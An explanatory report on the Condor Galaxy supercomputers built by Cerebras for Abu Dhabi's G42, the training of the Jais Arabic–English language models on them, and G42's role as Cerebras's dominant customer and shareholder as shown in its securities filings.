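# Inception, G42 and Cerebras: the Condor Galaxy supercomputers, the training of Jais and the US security review

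## The companies and the Condor Galaxy agreement, as announced

Condor Galaxy is a group of supercomputers for training AI models. The American chipmaker Cerebras Systems began building it in 2023 for G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi. Inception, an AI developer that G42 owns, used the first machine to train Jais, a family of language models that work in Arabic and English. Cerebras and G42 planned nine machines. They have published specifications for three, all in the United States. In 2026, G42 agreed terms for another in India.

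G42 was both a customer of Cerebras and a shareholder, and for a time it supplied more than four fifths of Cerebras's revenue. The US government reviewed the relationship on national-security grounds while Cerebras was trying to list its shares. Most public knowledge of the machines comes from press releases, which are good evidence of what the companies planned, when they planned it and how much computing capacity they attributed to each machine. The releases cannot show how much was paid or how much of the capacity was used.

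### The companies

Cerebras makes unusually large chips. A chip factory normally prints many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer and then cuts them apart. Cerebras keeps the wafer in one piece and sells it as a single processor, the wafer-scale engine, so that data can stay on the chip instead of travelling between many smaller ones. In the prospectus for its share sale, Cerebras (2026) gives the area of the third-generation engine as 46,225 square millimetres, 58 times that of Nvidia's B200 chip. Each CS-2 computer holds one second-generation engine, and each CS-3 holds one third-generation engine. A Condor Galaxy machine is a cluster of these computers.

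Cerebras dates from 2016 and had little revenue before 2023, so it was still short of customers when it made the agreement with G42. It listed on the Nasdaq in May 2026, and its product page *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* includes a newer computer, the CS-4. In November 2026, International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* put the company's future revenue commitments at $26.1 billion.

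G42 (Group 42 Holding) has businesses in energy, finance, cloud computing, security and healthcare. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), also in Abu Dhabi, is a research university devoted to AI. It helped develop Jais and later became a large Cerebras customer itself.

Inception took part in the agreement as a user. G42's July 2023 announcement names Cerebras and G42 as the partners and does not mention Inception. The executive quoted for the Abu Dhabi side ran G42 Cloud, a different subsidiary. G42 Cloud and Inception became the basis of a new G42 company, Core42, in 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Core42 to build AI supercomputer in Texas with Cerebras WSE-3 chips*. That article names Core42 as the developer of Jais, and in a November 2023 company release Core42's chief AI officer described the Jais models as his team's launches. Jais is therefore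 credited to both Inception and Core42, probably because the credit moved with the staff, though the announcements do not make clear how much of Inception joined the new company and how much continued separately.

### The July 2023 agreement

Cerebras and G42 announced Condor Galaxy on July 20, 2023. They planned nine linked supercomputers with a total of 576 CS-2 computers and a combined speed of 36 exaFLOPS. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second. The first machine, Condor Galaxy 1 (CG-1), would have 64 CS-2s and run at 4 exaFLOPS. CG-2 and CG-3 would be copies of it elsewhere in the United States. The companies planned to join all three into one system of 192 CS-2s, then add six more machines in 2024.

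The design was supposed to make such a cluster behave like one computer. Engineers using ordinary graphics chips often have to split a large model across many processors, which takes time and rare skill. Cerebras instead stores the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) outside the chips and sends them in one layer at a time, a method called weight streaming. Every CS-2 receives the same layer and works on its own share of the training text, so adding computers divides the text further without changing the model. G42 promised in its announcement that CG-1's speed would rise almost in proportion to the number of CS-2s used for a job, up to 64. It also said that CG-1 in its standard form could handle models of up to 600 billion weights.

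On the timetable the two companies' own copies of the announcement disagree. In G42's version CG-2 and CG-3 would follow "by the end of the year", while the version from Cerebras (2023) has early 2024. A more exact schedule comes from the trade journalist Nick Flaherty. As Flaherty, in *Cerebras delivers 4exaFLOP AI supercomputer*, set it out, there would be four phases:

| Phase | Date | CS-2 computers in all | Sites | Stated speed in all |
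|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2023 | 32 | 1 | 2 exaFLOPS |
| 2 | Last quarter of 2023 | 64 | 1 | 4 exaFLOPS |
| 3 | First half of 2024 | 192 | 3 | 12 exaFLOPS |
| 4 | Second half of 2024 | 576 | 9 | 36 exaFLOPS |

On launch day, G42 presented CG-1 as a 4-exaFLOPS machine that was already available, with 64 CS-2 computers linked together, but half of those computers had not yet arrived.

G42's announcement did not include a price, and press reports differed. Flaherty reported a $100 million deal for CG-1 alone, while *AI Chip Challenger Gains Traction*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same sum for the first three machines. Shilov (2023), in *Cerebras to Enable 'Condor Galaxy' Network of AI Supercomputers*, reported a cost of more than $900 million for the whole project. Nine machines at $100 million each would cost $900 million, which favours Flaherty's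 reading. If $100 million covered three machines, the other six would have to cost over $800 million. Data Center Dynamics describes the $900 million as spending on the development of Jais, but this looks like a mistake, since Shilov, writing the day after the announcement, gave it as the cost of the supercomputers. All these figures are contract values or estimates, not records of payment.

### Ownership, operation and location

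According to G42's announcement, CG-1 was in a Colovore data centre in Santa Clara, California, and Cerebras would operate it under US law so that adversary states could not use it. CG-1 was the first dedicated supercomputer that Cerebras had built with a partner and also managed. Both companies could rent out time on it as a cloud service.

Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, said the United States was chosen for speed of delivery and because G42 wanted to expand beyond the Middle East, in remarks quoted by 311 Institute's *Cerebras and G42 launch the world's largest AI supercomputer with 36 exaflops*. The California site also meant that the chips for CG-1 did not have to leave the United States.

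It is reasonable to infer that G42 owned the machines, although the 2023 announcements do not say so outright. Flaherty wrote that G42 commissioned CG-1 and that Cerebras "manages and operates CG-1 for G42", which suggests that the machine was G42's property. The accounts in the 2026 prospectus also support this inference. G42 supplied 85% of Cerebras's revenue in 2024, while cloud and other services brought in only 27% of the total. Even if G42 had bought all of those services, at least two thirds of its spending that year must have gone on hardware. Cerebras also reports in the prospectus that it runs large clusters on behalf of some customers, so G42 could have owned a machine and left Cerebras to operate it. The accounts do not, however, link the hardware to a particular Condor Galaxy machine.

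### What 4 exaFLOPS means

The headline speed of 4 exaFLOPS is a peak that few models could reach. It works out at 62.5 petaFLOPS for each of CG-1's 64 CS-2 computers (a petaFLOPS is a thousandth of an exaFLOPS). Cerebras arrived at that number the same way as it had for Andromeda, an earlier and smaller machine with 16 CS-2s. In announcing Andromeda, Cerebras (2022) gave two speeds for the same 16-bit arithmetic: more than 1 exaFLOPS of "AI compute" and 120 petaFLOPS of "dense compute". For each CS-2, 1 exaFLOPS of AI compute is also 62.5 petaFLOPS, while the dense figure is 7.5 petaFLOPS.

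The two figures differ in how they treat zeros. Training a model consists largely of multiplying numbers by weights and adding up the results. Where a weight is zero, the product is zero, and a chip designed to detect this can save time by skipping the multiplication. Dense speed counts only the operations the chip performs, while the higher figure, sparse speed, also counts the ones it skips. The ratio of 62.5 to 7.5 is a little over eight to one, so if skipping saves time in exact proportion, the higher figure corresponds to a model in which about 88% of the weights are zero.

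At the dense rate of 7.5 petaFLOPS per computer, CG-1's 64 computers would reach 480 petaFLOPS, or about 0.48 exaFLOPS. Cerebras has not published this figure for CG-1. It is calculated from Andromeda, which uses the same computer with the same headline rate. The specifications in Wccftech's *Cerebras Unveils 4 Exaflops Condor Galaxy 1 AI Supercomputer* also give the 4 exaFLOPS as a speed "with sparsity", a qualification missing from G42's announcement. At the dense rate, the planned 36 exaFLOPS would have been about 4.3.

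Cerebras has some basis for using the larger, sparse figure. In its Andromeda announcement, the company claims it can train models with more than 90% of their weights at zero without losing accuracy, and the sparse figure has some meaning for such models. Most language models have very few zero weights, though, so the dense figure is their upper limit. The dense figure is also safer for comparisons. Flaherty's article rates the full network at nine times the power of Nvidia's Israel-1 supercomputer, but that ratio holds only if both makers treat zeros in the same way.

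### From nine planned machines to three

The companies carried out the first part of the plan more or less on time. Industry Today's *Cerebras and G42 Complete 4 exaFLOP AI Supercomputer* (2023), a reprint of a November 15 press release, announced that CG-1 was complete and that work had begun on CG-2, also in California. In March 2024, Cerebras (2024) described both machines as delivered and announced that construction had begun on CG-3 in Dallas, Texas.

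| Machine | Site | Computers | Stated peak speed | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-1 | Santa Clara, California | 64 CS-2 | 4 exaFLOPS | Complete by November 2023 |
| CG-2 | California | 64 CS-2 | 4 exaFLOPS | Delivered by March 2024 |
| CG-3 | Dallas, Texas | 64 CS-3 | 8 exaFLOPS | Due in the second quarter of 2024; completion date unknown |
| CG-4 to CG-9 | Undisclosed | 384 CS-2 planned | 24 exaFLOPS planned | Due in 2024; no sign of construction under these names |
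| Condor Galaxy India | India | 64 CS-3 | 8 exaFLOPS | Terms agreed in May 2026 |

CG-3 departed from the original design by using the newer CS-3. Cerebras says the CS-3 has a peak of 125 petaFLOPS, twice the CS-2's, at the same price and power. CG-3's 64 systems therefore have a combined peak of 8 exaFLOPS. If the doubling applies equally to dense arithmetic, CG-3 would reach a little under 1 exaFLOPS on an ordinary model, but Cerebras does not appear to have published a dense figure for the CS-3.

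It is hard to establish whether CG-3 was finished on schedule. Neither company seems to have issued a completion notice. The March 2024 release included CG-3 in the network's "current total" of 16 exaFLOPS, though the companies announced that same day that they were breaking ground on it. As with CG-1, the stated capacity exceeded the installed capacity. CG-3 has very probably been running since some date after March 2024, because Cerebras' *AI Supercomputer*, a web page from about 2025, describes it in the present tense, and in May 2026 G42 wrote that it and Cerebras "operate several clusters" in the United States through Condor Galaxy.

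The companies seem to have dropped their original plan for the other six machines. Shilov reported in 2023 that these would be located in various parts of the world. The companies' March 2024 release no longer mentioned nine machines or 36 exaFLOPS, and Feldman spoke only of "follow-on supercomputers" that would bring the total to tens of exaFLOPS. The faster CS-3 may be part of the reason. After CG-3 the network was 20 exaFLOPS short of its target, and 160 CS-3s, or two and a half machines of CG-3's size, would have closed the gap.

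Condor Galaxy may have expanded without an announcement. Cerebras' undated web page, *Condor Galaxy*, lists the network's capacity as over 20 exaFLOPS, at least 4 more than the three known machines supply. The difference is equivalent to about 32 additional CS-3s, but the page gives no breakdown. According to the prospectus, Cerebras' installed computers total more than 100 exaFLOPS, but that figure covers all its customers and its own data centres, so it doesn't explain the difference.

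The March 2024 release lists several models that the companies trained on Condor Galaxy, including Jais and Med42, a medical model trained in one weekend on CG-1. Data Center Dynamics adds that Jais was trained on only part of CG-1. The list shows that the machines were used, but not how many hours they were idle.

The Condor Galaxy machine in India is the first that the companies have announced for a named site outside the United States. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *G42, Mohamed Bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Cerebras partner* (2026) describes it as a joint project with India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, a government research body. G42 announced it during an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 and MBZUAI join US firm Cerebras* (2026), the head of G42's Indian business stressed that India would keep full sovereignty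 over its data. The commercial terms followed on May 15, according to Aletihad's *G42, India formalise commercial framework for Condor Galaxy India AI Supercomputer* (2026).

Under those terms, G42 and the Indian centre will install, run and maintain the 64 CS-3s, whereas in California Cerebras operated CG-1 itself, under American law. There is no public sign yet that the new machine is running.

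## How the Jais models were trained on Condor Galaxy

Inception, MBZUAI and Cerebras trained the first Jais model on part of CG-1 in 2023, and later used CG-1 and CG-2 to train its successor, Jais 2. Their technical papers on both models, which Cerebras staff co-wrote, give model sizes, amounts of training text and numbers of computers, but the descriptions of the hardware don't include training times.

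### One training step

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. At each step, the model processes a batch of text and the computer measures its prediction errors. The computer then works backwards through the model's layers to calculate a gradient for each weight, which shows how a small change in that weight would affect the error. An optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Both generations of Jais used the AdamW optimizer, which also keeps two running averages for each weight.

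For weight streaming, Condor Galaxy has two pieces of equipment besides the CS-2s, as Sahu, Jia and colleagues (2023) explain in *Jais and Jais-chat*. MemoryX is a large memory outside the chips that holds the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's averages. SwarmX is the network between MemoryX and the CS-2s. One step goes as follows:

1. MemoryX sends out the weights of the first layer, and SwarmX delivers a copy to every CS-2.
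2. Each CS-2 applies that layer to its own part of the batch. The next layer follows, and so on to the last.
3. The CS-2s go back through the layers in reverse order, receiving the weights again, and calculate gradients for their own parts of the batch.
4. SwarmX adds up the gradients from all the CS-2s and passes the totals to MemoryX.
5. MemoryX updates the weights, and the next step begins.

The model is stored off the chip because it would not fit. Training with AdamW commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and the two averages. The first Jais, with 13 billion weights, therefore needs about 208 GB. A CS-2 has 40 GB on its chip, according to *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), a study of language-model training that used CG-2. The weights alone would take up 26 GB, leaving little room for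 the intermediate results of each layer. The chip's memory is also divided among its processing cores. *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) gives 48 KB per core, which implies more than 800,000 cores. The newer chip in the CS-3 has only slightly more memory, at 44 GB, according to the hardware review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

Engineers training a model too large for one graphics chip (GPU) can place different layers on different GPUs, split the arithmetic inside a layer, and run several copies of the whole arrangement on different text. Combining all three is called 3D parallelism. The work has to be well balanced across the GPUs, because one that finishes early has to wait for the others. GPU clusters can also fetch weights layer by layer using fully sharded data parallelism, which spreads the stored model across the GPUs instead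 of keeping it in a separate memory.

The drawback of weight streaming is network traffic, because the whole model has to be sent to the CS-2s at every step, no matter how much text they are processing. The method therefore works best with large batches, which keep each CS-2 computing while the next layer arrives.

### The first Jais model

Jais was an attempt to build a good Arabic model despite a shortage of Arabic text. Sahu and colleagues collected 55 billion tokens of Arabic and added 18 billion by machine-translating English Wikipedia articles and books, for a total of 72 billion (the figures are rounded). A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, or 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion weights. The team made up the difference by adding English text and computer code and by going through the Arabic text 1.6 times.

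| Text | Tokens used in training | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, after repetition | 116 billion | 29% |
| English | 232 billion | 59% |
| Computer code | 46 billion | 12% |
| Total (rounded) | 395 billion | 100% |

The Jais team also built its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In the team's tests, the tokenizer for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, used about 4.2 tokens per Arabic word, while the Jais tokenizer used 1.05. Because the computation needed for training depends on the number of tokens, processing the same Arabic text took about a quarter as much computation.

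The team trained models of several sizes on Arabic alone and on mixtures of Arabic and English, then measured how well each predicted unseen Arabic text. Adding English made the smallest models worse at Arabic but improved the models with 6.7 billion and 13 billion weights. The 13-billion-weight model trained on two parts English to one part Arabic did better than a 30-billion-weight model trained only on Arabic.

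This is good evidence that English text can partly make up for scarce Arabic. It is weaker evidence about model size, because the 30-billion-parameter model had very little text for its size, between two and four tokens per parameter, depending on whether the team repeated the Arabic. It was probably also trained with less total computation. The team did not test every size with every mixture, so the best ratio remained uncertain.

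Sahu and colleagues did all their experiments on CG-1 and used 16 CS-2s for the final runs. That was a quarter of the CS-2s planned for the machine and half of those Cerebras had installed by the July 2023 launch. They then trained a chat version, Jais-chat, on about 10 million pairs of instructions and answers.

### How much computation the first model took

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the main run took about 6 × 13 billion × 395 billion, or 3.1 × 10²² operations. Sixteen CS-2s have a combined dense peak of 120 petaFLOPS, the figure Cerebras gave for its Andromeda machine. At that speed the run would have lasted three days.

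The training run seems to have lasted much longer. A technology consultant quoted by AGBI, a Gulf business publication, said it took 21 days. If that is right and all 16 computers ran throughout, their combined speed averaged about 17 petaFLOPS, or 14% of the dense peak. Well-tuned GPU runs often reach around 40%. The comparison is rough, since the 21 days may include pauses or other work and the figure does not come from the developers. Still, it suggests that the chips were idle much of the time or that the run was far from continuous.

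The paper's batch size and step count do not match its total of 395 billion tokens. Sahu and colleagues report batches of 3,392 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long, and 100,551 steps. That makes 699 billion tokens, which would raise the estimated computation to 5.5 × 10²² operations. The total of 395 billion is almost certainly correct, because it matches the amounts of Arabic, English and code, and Inception repeats it in *Jais-13b*, its public description of the model. The batch size is probably the mistake, since a batch of 1,920 sequences would produce 395.4 billion tokens in the same number of steps. The figure of 3,392 may belong to another run, such as the training of Jais-chat.

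### Between Jais and Jais 2

Core42, the G42 company that took over part of Inception's work, released a larger model, Jais-30B, later in 2023. Feldman, the Cerebras chief executive, said that the release came less than eight weeks after the 13-billion-parameter model and that the team had used CG-1.

A broader family followed in 2024. Inception's *Jais Family Model Card* lists eight sizes, from 590 million to 70 billion weights. The developers made some of these models, including the largest, by taking an existing model that was strongest in English and continuing its training with Arabic. This takes much less computation than training a model from scratch, but the result depends on another developer's model.

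Condor Galaxy was also a shared research machine. *Beyond Random Sampling*, a paper that tests whether the order of the training text matters, describes a priority queue for jobs on the system. Operators could change the number of CS-2s assigned to a job while it ran because, with weight streaming, no CS-2 permanently holds a particular part of the model.

### Jais 2

Cerebras (2025) announced the release of Jais 2 on December 9, 2025, and the developers' paper, *Jais 2* (2026), followed in August 2026. The team trained two models from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. It had 624 billion tokens of Arabic, compared with 72 billion in 2023. Most of the increase came from reprocessing the earlier collection with less aggressive filters, which removed only the noisy parts of many documents instead of discarding them whole. The team also added poetry, textbooks, religious works and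 about 600 million tokens of selected dialect text.

The final mixture was 28% Arabic, 40% general web text, 20% mathematics, 10% code and 2% synthetic text. The 624 billion Arabic tokens are 28% of about 2.2 trillion, which matches the overall total in the paper. The team raised the Arabic share to 28% so that it could use all its Arabic text. In tests on a model with 6.7 billion parameters, using more English than Arabic still worked best, as it had for the first Jais, even though the Arabic collection was now far larger. The best ratio in these tests was 1.5 to 1.

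Training the larger model took an estimated 6 × 70 billion × 2.2 trillion operations, or about 9 × 10²³, which is 30 times as many as for the first Jais. The team used up to 64 CS-2s from CG-1 and CG-2 for the final runs. At their full dense speed, the main run would take 22 days. At 14% of that speed, the rate implied by the reported time for the first Jais, it would take about five months.

Cerebras claims in its press release that Jais 2 needed "only a fraction of compute" used for earlier models of similar size. This is plausible, because Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter version took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations, seven times as many as Jais 2. But the saving in this comparison comes entirely from using less text, so it isn't evidence about the efficiency of the hardware. A GPU cluster would save the same number of operations by stopping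 at 2.2 trillion tokens.

### Which parts ran on GPUs

After the main training, the team turned Jais 2 into an assistant using more than 20 million instruction–answer pairs and over 200,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. This work also ran on Condor Galaxy, except for GRPO, which ran on Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method in which a model writes several answers to a question and training favours those that score above the group's average.

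It is unclear whether GRPO affected the models that people can download. *Jais 2* includes GRPO in its introduction but states in a footnote that it was an experiment and played no part in the released models. In its own account of the project, Cerebras describes a final GRPO phase that improved long conversations. The footnote is more specific and probably correct. It also fits better with Cerebras's claim that Jais 2 was the first leading-edge model trained "end-to-end" on its hardware, a claim that would be wrong if GRPO had been the last stage of training for the released model.

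The larger model's public chat app runs on Cerebras hardware, at up to 2,000 tokens per second according to the paper. That is the speed of answering users and doesn't show how fast the model was trained.

### How well Jais 2 performs

Jais 2 did best on general tests of Arabic. The Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2 is a set of multiple-choice tests, and the team used six of them. AraGen has 279 questions that call for written answers, which another language model grades. The table compares the 70-billion-weight Jais 2 with the best-scoring open model of more than 13 billion weights from another developer.

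| Test | Jais 2 70B | Best open rival | Jais 70B of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard 2 | 79.4 | 74.2 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 63.5 |
| AraGen | 70.7 | 62.6 (Qwen2.5 72B) | Not listed |
| Identifying Arabic dialects | 59.8 | 50.0 (Gemma 3 27B) | 50.6 |
| Arabic culture | 69.6 | 68.6 (Qwen2.5 72B) | 58.2 |
| Questions about Islam | 76.0 | 76.3 (Qwen2.5 72B) | 65.0 |
| Translation into dialects and standard languages | 19.7 | 25.2 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 17.7 |
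| Twelve English tests | 66.6 | 69.5 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 61.3 |

The translation scores use BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation; the other scores are percentages. The smaller Jais 2 also led its size class on the first two tests, with 72.4 and 58.6.

Jais 2 improves on the 2024 model by a large and consistent margin, and it has a substantial lead on the first two tests. The other results are more mixed than the paper's commentary suggests. The team says Jais 2 70B is the best open model at translating from standard Arabic or English into dialects, but two versions of Llama scored higher on average. On questions about Islamic inheritance law, Jais 2 scored 39% and Qwen2.5 scored 55%.

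The developers ran these comparisons themselves, and some of the rival scores look unreliable. Qwen3-8B scored 5% on a five-option test of Arabic cooking, where guessing would score about 20%. A score that far below chance usually means that the scoring program could not read the answers. The main rivals also date from 2024 and 2025, so the table shows how Jais 2 compared at its release, not how it compares with the models of late 2026.

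### Does training scale to 64 computers?

G42 promised near-proportional scaling up to 64 CS-2s when it announced CG-1. *Jais 2* reports that 64 CS-2s gave "close to a 64× speedup" over one. Scaling like this is reasonable to expect because SwarmX copies the weights and adds up the gradients inside the network, so MemoryX does not have to deal with every CS-2 separately.

The speedup from adding CS-2s must have a limit, though. If the batch stays the same, each additional CS-2 leaves less text for the others, but sending a layer takes just as long. With 64 CS-2s and the largest Jais 2 batch of 1,920 sequences, each CS-2 has 30 sequences to process. With enough CS-2s, each would finish its share before the next layer arrived. A larger batch raises the limit, but beyond a certain size it adds little to what the model learns at each step. The Jais 2 team doubled its batch from 960 only after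 measuring how much the gradients varied from one piece of text to another.

The team gives no timings to support the 64-fold figure. A single CS-2 would need almost four years to train the larger model even at its dense peak, so the comparison must come from a short test, a smaller model or a calculation. *Beyond Random Sampling* also describes scaling as linear up to 64 CS-2s. However, it gives no measurements and explains MemoryX and SwarmX in almost the same words as the 2023 Jais paper, so it does not count as independent confirmation.

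The best published measurements come from an earlier project. For *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), Cerebras researchers trained seven models on Andromeda with between 1 and 16 CS-2s. They recorded how much useful arithmetic each CS-2 did, relative to a single CS-2 training the smallest model:

| Model size (weights) | CS-2s | Sequences per CS-2 | Relative rate per CS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 million | 1 | 120 | 1.00 |
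| 256 million | 1 | 264 | 1.00 |
| 590 million | 1 | 264 | 0.92 |
| 1.3 billion | 4 | 132 | 0.96 |
| 2.7 billion | 4 | 132 | 0.96 |
| 6.7 billion | 16 | 65 | 1.05 |
| 13 billion | 12 | 45 | 1.02 |

The rates barely fall, and the 13-billion model closely matches the first Jais, with the same number of layers and the same width. However, the models grew along with the number of computers, and larger models often use a chip more efficiently, which could hide losses in the network. A direct test would run one model on 1, 4, 16 and 64 CS-2s. These results make near-linear scaling credible up to about 16 computers, the number used for the first Jais, but the only evidence for 64 is the developers' own claim.

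Even good scaling would not show that Condor Galaxy was faster or cheaper than a GPU cluster. Every rate in the table is relative to another Cerebras run, so the rates would be the same whether every CS-2 worked at 14% of its peak or at 50%. Settling the question would require training the same model on the same text to the same quality with both kinds of hardware, and publishing the time, electricity and cost of each. Neither Jais paper reports such a comparison. The papers do support the claim that training was simpler on Condor Galaxy, because the developers trained a 70-billion-weight model without having to divide it among chips.

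## G42 as customer and shareholder in Cerebras's filings

Cerebras's securities filings show how much of its revenue came from G42. The filings are stronger evidence than press releases because independent auditors check the annual accounts and investors can sue over false statements.

### Two customers in Abu Dhabi

G42 supplied 83% of Cerebras's revenue in 2023, the year the Condor Galaxy agreement began, and 87% in the first half of 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO, shows rapid revenue growth and declining losses* (2024), an article on Cerebras's first S-1 (the document a company files before it sells shares to the public). In its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras reports that G42 supplied 85% of revenue in all of 2024 and 24% in 2025, when MBZUAI supplied another 62%. The table's dollar amounts for each customer are these percentages multiplied by total revenue.

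| Period | Total revenue | G42 | MBZUAI | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $24.6 million | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| 2023 | $78.7 million | $65 million (83%) | Not listed | At least 83% |
| First half of 2024 | $136.4 million | $119 million (87%) | Not listed | At least 87% |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | $247 million (85%) | Not listed | At least 85% |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | $122 million (24%) | $316 million (62%) | 86% |
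| First quarter of 2026 | $193.4 million | $21 million (11%) | $122 million (63%) | 74% |

All of Cerebras's other customers together brought in about $13 million in 2023, roughly half of the company's total revenue for 2022.

G42's share of Cerebras's revenue fell from 85% to 24%, mostly because sales shifted to another Abu Dhabi buyer, MBZUAI, rather than to a wider range of customers. G42's own purchases halved in 2025, but the two buyers' combined share hardly changed. Without MBZUAI, Cerebras's revenue would have been about $194 million that year, a third less than in 2024.

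The figures for the first quarter of 2026 come from Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company's first quarterly report after its listing, which refers to its main customers as "Customer A" and "Customer B". Customer A appears to be MBZUAI, because it owed 78% of Cerebras's unpaid invoices at the end of 2025 and the prospectus gives the same share for MBZUAI. Customer B is related to Customer A, so it is almost certainly G42. The same report shows that G42 was still the larger customer in the first quarter of 2025, when it supplied 64% of revenue, or about $64 million. G42 spent less than that in the other nine months of the year, while MBZUAI's purchases rose from $24 million in the first quarter to an average of almost $100 million in each of the next three.

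In both documents, Cerebras describes G42 and MBZUAI as "related parties with respect to each other". Under US accounting rules, this can mean that one organisation controls or significantly influences the other, or that a third party has such power over both. Cerebras does not specify which applies. The rules also require a company to count customers as one if it knows they are under common control. Cerebras lists the two separately, so it presumably did not treat them as being under common control. For an investor, their combined share is the better measure of risk, because a US export rule or a change of policy in Abu Dhabi could affect both at once.

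Cerebras's breakdown of revenue by region hides part of this dependence because it goes by the customer's billing address. In the first quarter of 2025, Cerebras recorded $74.9 million in the United States and $24.6 million in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The second figure is almost the same as MBZUAI's purchases, so Cerebras must have billed most of G42's purchases to an American address. That would be consistent with G42's machines being in California and Texas, although a billing address does not prove where a machine is.

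Tom's Hardware reported that G42 agreed in May 2024 to buy $1.43 billion of Cerebras products by March 2025. From January 2024 to March 2026, G42's purchases totaled only about $390 million, or $828 million including MBZUAI's. Cerebras records hardware revenue when it delivers a machine, so G42 could have ordered and partly paid for machines that arrived later. MBZUAI may have taken over orders that G42 had promised to place, which would explain why G42's spending fell as MBZUAI's rose, but the revenue figures alone cannot confirm this.

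### Advance payments and dependence

G42 and MBZUAI also financed Cerebras by paying for machines in advance. Cerebras made an operating loss of $101 million in 2024, but its operations brought in $452 million of cash. Most of the difference came from customers' deposits. Cerebras held about $640 million of these deposits at the end of 2024 (calculated from its 2025 accounts), more than its cash balance of $582 million. Its financing activities, such as selling shares, raised only $112 million that year.

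This supports the view of G42 as an anchor customer, whose large early orders help a young company grow. A chipmaker has to pay for designs and components long before it delivers a computer, and Cerebras says the advance payments reduced the capital it needed. Few other customers were willing to commit that much money to an unusual processor. As sales grew, Cerebras's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products and services) rose from 12% in 2022 to 42% in 2024.

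Many of the same figures also support the view that Cerebras was dangerously exposed. In a draft S-1 from August 2024, Cerebras (2024) acknowledged that "one primary customer" supported a substantial portion of its business. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* (2024) predicted strong sales through the first half of 2025, provided that G42 bought as much hardware as it seemed inclined to. Sales grew to $203 million in that half-year, but G42's purchases soon fell and MBZUAI made up the difference. Cerebras's deposits also fell by $286 million in 2025, as it delivered machines that customers had already paid for. That drop helped push its operating cash flow to negative $10 million, despite much higher revenue.

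Both views are right, but about different periods. G42's money was a clear advantage in 2023 and 2024, when Cerebras had few alternatives. By 2025 the danger of losing G42 had become real, and Cerebras avoided a fall in revenue only because a related customer increased its orders. Sales to everyone else grew from about $44 million in 2024 to $71 million in 2025, but were still too small to make up for such a loss.

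### The $335 million share agreement

Before G42 became a large customer of Cerebras, it reportedly invested about $40 million in 2021 for roughly 1% of the company, implying a valuation of around $4 billion. When Cerebras filed its 2024 S-1, G42 held less than 5% of the ordinary Class A shares, according to Tom's Hardware, and could acquire more depending on how much it bought from Cerebras.

G42 was supposed to make a much larger investment later. Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO* reported that G42 could acquire another $335 million of shares by April 2025. The reported terms covered more than 22 million shares, at about $15 each. Cerebras accounted for the deal as a forward contract, which commits both sides to a future sale at an agreed price, although "could acquire" suggests an option.

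Such a contract can produce large paper losses for the company selling the shares. If the shares rise in value before the sale, the company will have to hand over shares worth more than the money it receives. It records the difference as a liability, re-estimates it every quarter, and reports any increase as a loss, although it has paid nothing.

In the prospectus, Cerebras reports losses on a forward contract of $30 million in the second quarter of 2024, $297 million in the third and $74 million in the fourth. The losses total $401 million, five sixths of its net loss for the year. In the second quarter of 2025, the contract liability came off its books, producing a non-cash gain of $363.3 million that was unrelated to computer sales. Cerebras reported a net profit of $237.8 million for 2025, but would have lost $125.5 million without this gain.

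Cerebras links the gain to an agreement to sell Series F preferred shares, a class of stock sold to private investors. The dates and amounts match G42's agreement. The losses began in the quarter when G42 committed to the purchase, and the gain came in the quarter of its reported deadline. The $363.3 million gain is about $16 for each of the 22 million shares. Adding the agreed price of $15 implies that each share was worth around $31. Cerebras sold new preferred shares later in 2025 for an average of about $36.

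G42 probably never bought most of these shares. If it had, Cerebras would have added the liability to the recorded value of the shares it issued instead of recording a gain. The share counts in the quarterly report also support this. Cerebras had 82.9 million preferred shares both at the end of 2024 and three months later. It issued 30.4 million more during the rest of 2025, but their average price of $36 is hard to reconcile with a large sale to G42 at $15.

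A small part of the agreement may still have gone ahead. The losses on the contract were $38 million larger than the gain, and Cerebras issued some Series F-1 preferred shares in 2024. If it issued those shares under the same contract, that would explain the difference, but another investor could have bought them.

The end of the agreement was expensive for G42. The 22 million shares would have been worth about $4.1 billion at the $185 per share investors paid in the May 2026 sale.

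### How much of Cerebras G42 owns

G42 did acquire shares later, by a different route. Cerebras gave it a warrant (a right to buy shares at a fixed price) in December 2025 and another in April 2026. G42 used both in full:

| Warrant | Shares | Price per share | Estimated value when issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,857,516 | $0.01 | $152 million |
| April 2026 | 1,655,975 | $0.01 | $149 million |
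| Total | 3,513,491 | $0.01 | $302 million |

G42 paid about $35,000 for shares that were worth $650 million at the listing price. Cerebras treats the warrants as a kind of customer discount and will subtract their estimated value from its revenue as it makes the related sales, possibly until October 2031. The discount is about two and a half times what G42 spent with Cerebras in 2025, so Cerebras presumably expects much more business from Abu Dhabi.

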